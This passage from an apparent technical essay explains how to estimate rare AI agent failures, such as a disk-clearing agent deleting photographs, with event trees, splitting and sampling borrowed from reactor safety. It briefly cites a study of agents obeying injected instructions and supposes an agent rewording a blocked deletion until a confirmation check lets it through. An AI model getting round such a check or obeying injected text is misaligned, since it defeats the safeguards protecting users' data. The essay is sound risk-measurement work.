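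Past failures are another possible source. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of web agents on the same task and finds the last situation they shared before diverging. The runs most often diverged over whether to inspect the current page more closely. With one agent, GUI-Owl, 31% of the divergences began with the use of a filter. If similar situations keep preceding failures, a score could rise when a run enters one of them. But this requires a supply of failed runs. Web agents fail at ordinary tasks often enough to provide one, but an agent that destroys data once in 100,000 runs does not.

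The agent's internal activity might give earlier warning, as it did for the stories. The classifiers in the prompt-injection replay study did better than chance at picking out the states from which an agent would obey the injected instructions, which is some evidence that dangerous situations can be recognized in advance. Those agents obeyed fairly often, though, and the signs of a much rarer failure may be harder to detect.

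None of the tests described here used splitting on an agent with tools. Liu and colleagues worked with single responses, as did Eshra and colleagues. SCARCE used conversations with many turns, but the model had no tools. Yang, Mittal and colleagues give an agent that deletes a production database as a reason for their work on importance sampling, but they tested their method on small models because checking an estimate of a rare event takes a huge number of samples.

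The same difficulty would arise with agents, but it isn't prohibitive for moderately rare failures. Measuring how often the photographs are lost to within 10% would take 84,000 direct runs. At ten minutes each, these would take about 14 hours on 1,000 machines. A team could then check whether splitting gives the same answer with fewer runs, and try several score functions on the same agent.

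## Can a small event tree be kept, with sampling inside it?

An event tree for the disk-clearing agent could consist of a few events that people can name, such as "the agent picks the wrong folder". Sampled runs would supply the probability of each branch, and the tree would leave out the thousands of commands the agent might type. Reactor analysts have combined branching and sampling for two decades, though in a different order.

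### Drawing values first and branching second

Kloos and Peschke (2006) described MCDET (Monte Carlo Dynamic Event Tree), a method that the German reactor safety organisation GRS still develops. It branches on events with a few distinct outcomes, such as a valve that opens or sticks, and randomly samples quantities that vary continuously, such as the time an operator needs for a task. It builds a new tree for each set of sampled values.

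MCDET helps with a weakness of the Surry blackout study, which allowed only three battery lives and could have missed a danger at a value between them. Each MCDET tree could have a different battery life, so a hundred trees would leave few gaps.

*Results of an IDPSA* (Kloos and Peschke, 2018) applies the method to a total power failure at a pressurized water reactor. IDPSA, or integrated deterministic probabilistic safety analysis, combines a plant simulator with probabilities. Three valves had to keep opening and closing to limit the pressure. The software sampled the cycle at which a valve might fail, for example from its first 20. At that cycle, the run split into one branch where the valve worked and another where it stuck. The analysts drew 50 sets of values for uncertain quantities, such as failure probabilities, and built two trees for each set. The 100 trees contained 4,216 sequences,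 or about 42 each.

MCDET can also delay drawing a value until the run needs it. *Insights from an Integrated Deterministic Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Kloos, Peschke and Forell, 2014) gives the example of a component that becomes more likely to fail in a hot room. The paper's study of an oil fire produced about 2,400 sequences from 120 trees.

For an agent, the analyst would reverse the order, starting with one small tree, then sampling many runs and recording which branch each run took. The analyst would estimate the branch probabilities from these runs, whereas an MCDET user has to supply them.

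Sampling inside the tree would also avoid an awkward assumption that reactor analysts make about people. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Human-System Interactions*, Eraerds, Mateos Canals and colleagues (2024) modelled a control room crew that responds to a false alarm. A crew that misdiagnoses the problem might do almost anything next, and the researchers judged these actions too varied to predict or quantify. The model therefore assumes that the crew does nothing more to help, although a real crew might recover or make things worse. With an agent, the analyst can let the run continue and observe what the agent does.

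### Losing the photographs in three steps

Suppose a company tests the disk-clearing agent on copies of many employees' laptops. Before the agent deletes a folder, a separate program checks whether the folder looks important. The agent loses the photographs if three things happen (all the probabilities are invented):

- The agent picks the folder with the photographs, with a probability of 0.01.
- The confirmation check misses the mistake, with a probability of 0.1.
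- No backup exists, with a probability of 0.1.

Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, or one loss in 10,000 runs.

The third number might come from a survey which found that 10% of all photograph folders have no backup, but the folders that pass the first two steps aren't typical. A folder called "old_stuff" looks like junk, which could mislead both the agent and the check, and may also have led the employee to leave it out of the backups. If half of the cases that pass the first two steps have no backup, the probability of a loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the estimate based on the survey's 10%.

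| How the run ends | If 10% of these cases lack a backup | If 50% of these cases lack a backup |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the photographs alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The check catches the mistake | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| The company restores the photographs from a backup | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| The photographs are gone | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The analyst has to estimate each later probability from runs that went through the earlier events. Otherwise, the survey could give the wrong answer even if it were perfectly accurate.

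*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a shared cause. If two steps succeed exactly when a hidden condition is present, and that condition has probability r, then both steps succeed with probability r, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives r². For r = 0.01, the product is 100 times too low.

If the analyst knows only how often each event happens on average, the probability of all three happening could be as high as 0.01, the smallest of the three numbers. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a worst-case calculation for chains of tool calls that doesn't assume independence. Because the calculation is cautious, a monitor that uses it may block some harmless actions.

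### How many runs the tree saves

The tree doesn't make an estimate more precise by itself. Suppose the company runs the agent 10,000 times. In 100 runs it picks the wrong folder, in ten of those the check misses the mistake, and in five of those there is no backup. Multiplying the three fractions gives

100/10,000 × 10/100 × 5/10 = 5/10,000

which is exactly what the analyst would get by counting losses and ignoring the tree. The relative error is about 45% either way.

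The saving comes from spending extra runs where the data are thin, as splitting does. The analyst could save the 100 runs in which the agent picked the wrong folder and start ten continuations from each, just before the check. (The check needs some randomness, or all ten would give the same answer.) About 100 of the 1,000 continuations would get past the check, and about 50 of those would have no backup. In the ideal case, the relative error falls to

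√(0.0099 + 0.009 + 0.01) ≈ 17%

Direct sampling would need about 69,000 full runs to match this. The real error would be somewhat larger than 17%, because continuations of the same run share a disk, so either all of them have a backup or none do.

### Starting from a prepared situation

To save even more computation, the analyst could skip the first step, write a history in which the agent has already chosen "old_stuff", and run the agent from there. *AURA-Eval* tests models in roughly this way. It cuts off recorded runs at a risky decision and asks a model for its next thought and action. It uses 1,249 test items built from 157 original runs.

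In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published a method that keeps a small event tree for a whole task and samples inside it. They divided a dangerous task into milestones, prepared a starting situation for each, and ran the agent ten times from each. On one task with four milestones, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all 40 of their runs.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated what one can conclude from such a record. Ten failures at each of four milestones are still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% per milestone. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, one can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, or within 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% bound holds for only ten attempts.

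Retries matter for the photographs too. If the check stops the agent, the agent may reword its request and try again. If each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three tries gets through is 27%. The second event in the tree should therefore be "the check lets the deletion through at some point in the run", and the analyst should estimate its probability from runs in which the agent is free to try again.

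The milestone calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared situation. The tests can't confirm this. An agent that reached a milestone by itself may have learned something on the way that the prepared history leaves out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which reported that milestone estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. Prepared situations are useful for finding out whether a failure is possible, but risky as a source of branch probabilities.

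### Published risk models of AI

Several groups have published models that break harm from AI into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, recommends this general approach, in which modellers define plausible paths from a dangerous capability to actual harm and then give each step a probability. The evidence can come from benchmarks, experts, past incidents and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

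The most detailed of these models concern criminals and governments that use AI for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk from four quantities:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(attempt succeeds) × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into the network and then moving through it. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers get these probabilities from experts. They show an expert a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if this were the hardest task its AI could solve.

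Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, which is enough only if an attacker who reaches a step must have passed all the earlier ones. For one of the models, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine cybersecurity experts each gave up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To scale up the estimation, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

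On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Expert judgement makes sense for these models because nobody can run thousands of trials of a criminal gang's behaviour. It is harder to justify for an agent's own mistakes, which a developer can sample by running the agent repeatedly.

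Other risk models get their numbers differently. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Righetti's work on bioterrorism combines historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting, while Perrier borrows probability distributions from fields that seem similar. Neither approach samples the agent's own runs, so Phuong and colleagues' milestone tests are closer to the mixed design.

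Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can give a very different result from estimating the probability of the whole attack. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the chance that an attacker with an AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview takes over a network domain. Multiplying the phase probabilities gives 0.084, while evidence from complete attacks gives 0.60. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. The phase probabilities date from 2025 and may be too old. Success in one phase may also make success in the next more likely, or attackers may be able to bypass a phase.

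### Where to put a safeguard

One reason to keep the tree, even if counting losses gives the same estimate, is that the tree is easier to read than transcripts of failed runs.

The company can also intervene at each event. Suppose it adds a tool that makes a backup before every deletion and fails once in 100 times. The probability of a loss by this route falls from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. If the company instead bought a better check that missed 1% of mistakes rather than 10%, and half of the remaining cases still lacked a backup, the probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the backup tool looks like the better choice.

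The second calculation is less certain than the first, because the folders that even the better check gets wrong may be the ones that look most like junk, and perhaps none of them has a backup. If so, the probability would be 10⁻⁴. The analyst should therefore rerun the later steps after changing an earlier one.

More events would give more places to intervene, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that narrow steps are easier to estimate. But they also note that a broad question lets experts allow for methods that nobody has written down. For example, "the photographs leave their original folder" covers more routes than "the agent runs a delete command on the photographs".

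### Failures that fit no path

A tree leaves out every route to harm that bypasses its events. Risk models can include a "leak" term for such routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't included every path. Nejad and colleagues write that event trees in general depend on an analyst laying out all the sequences, and that for a new system it is hard to verify that none are missing.

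The photographs could be lost by several such routes. The agent might overwrite them with smaller copies, which isn't a deletion and doesn't trigger the check. Or the "backup" might be a cloud folder that mirrors the laptop, so deleting the photographs from the laptop would also delete them from the cloud. The tree would record the second run as safe, because a backup existed when the agent deleted the folder.

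Sampling can test for this. The analyst runs the unaltered agent from the beginning many times, and a program compares the photographs, including any backups, from before and after each run. For each loss, the analyst checks whether the three events occurred, then counts the losses that don't fit. The analyst should decide beforehand what counts as each event, or they may be tempted to force an odd case into the nearest path.

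Suppose 100,000 runs produce 80 losses, of which 50 follow the three-event path and 30 don't. The tree's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is right for that path, but the total risk is about 8 × 10⁻⁴. If 20 of the other 30 losses involve overwriting, the analyst can add a branch for that. The remaining ten can stay in a branch called "other", with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The analyst should then test the new tree on fresh runs, because the old ones were used to choose the new branch.

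Even if every observed loss fits the tree, the analyst can't put the leak at zero. After 10,000 runs without an unlisted loss, the 95% upper bound on the probability of such losses is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, more than half of the tree's estimate. Lowering the bound to 5 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 60,000 full runs, nearly the 69,000 that direct sampling needed to match the tree's precision. The extra continuations therefore save a lot of work on the listed path but very little on the search for unlisted ones.
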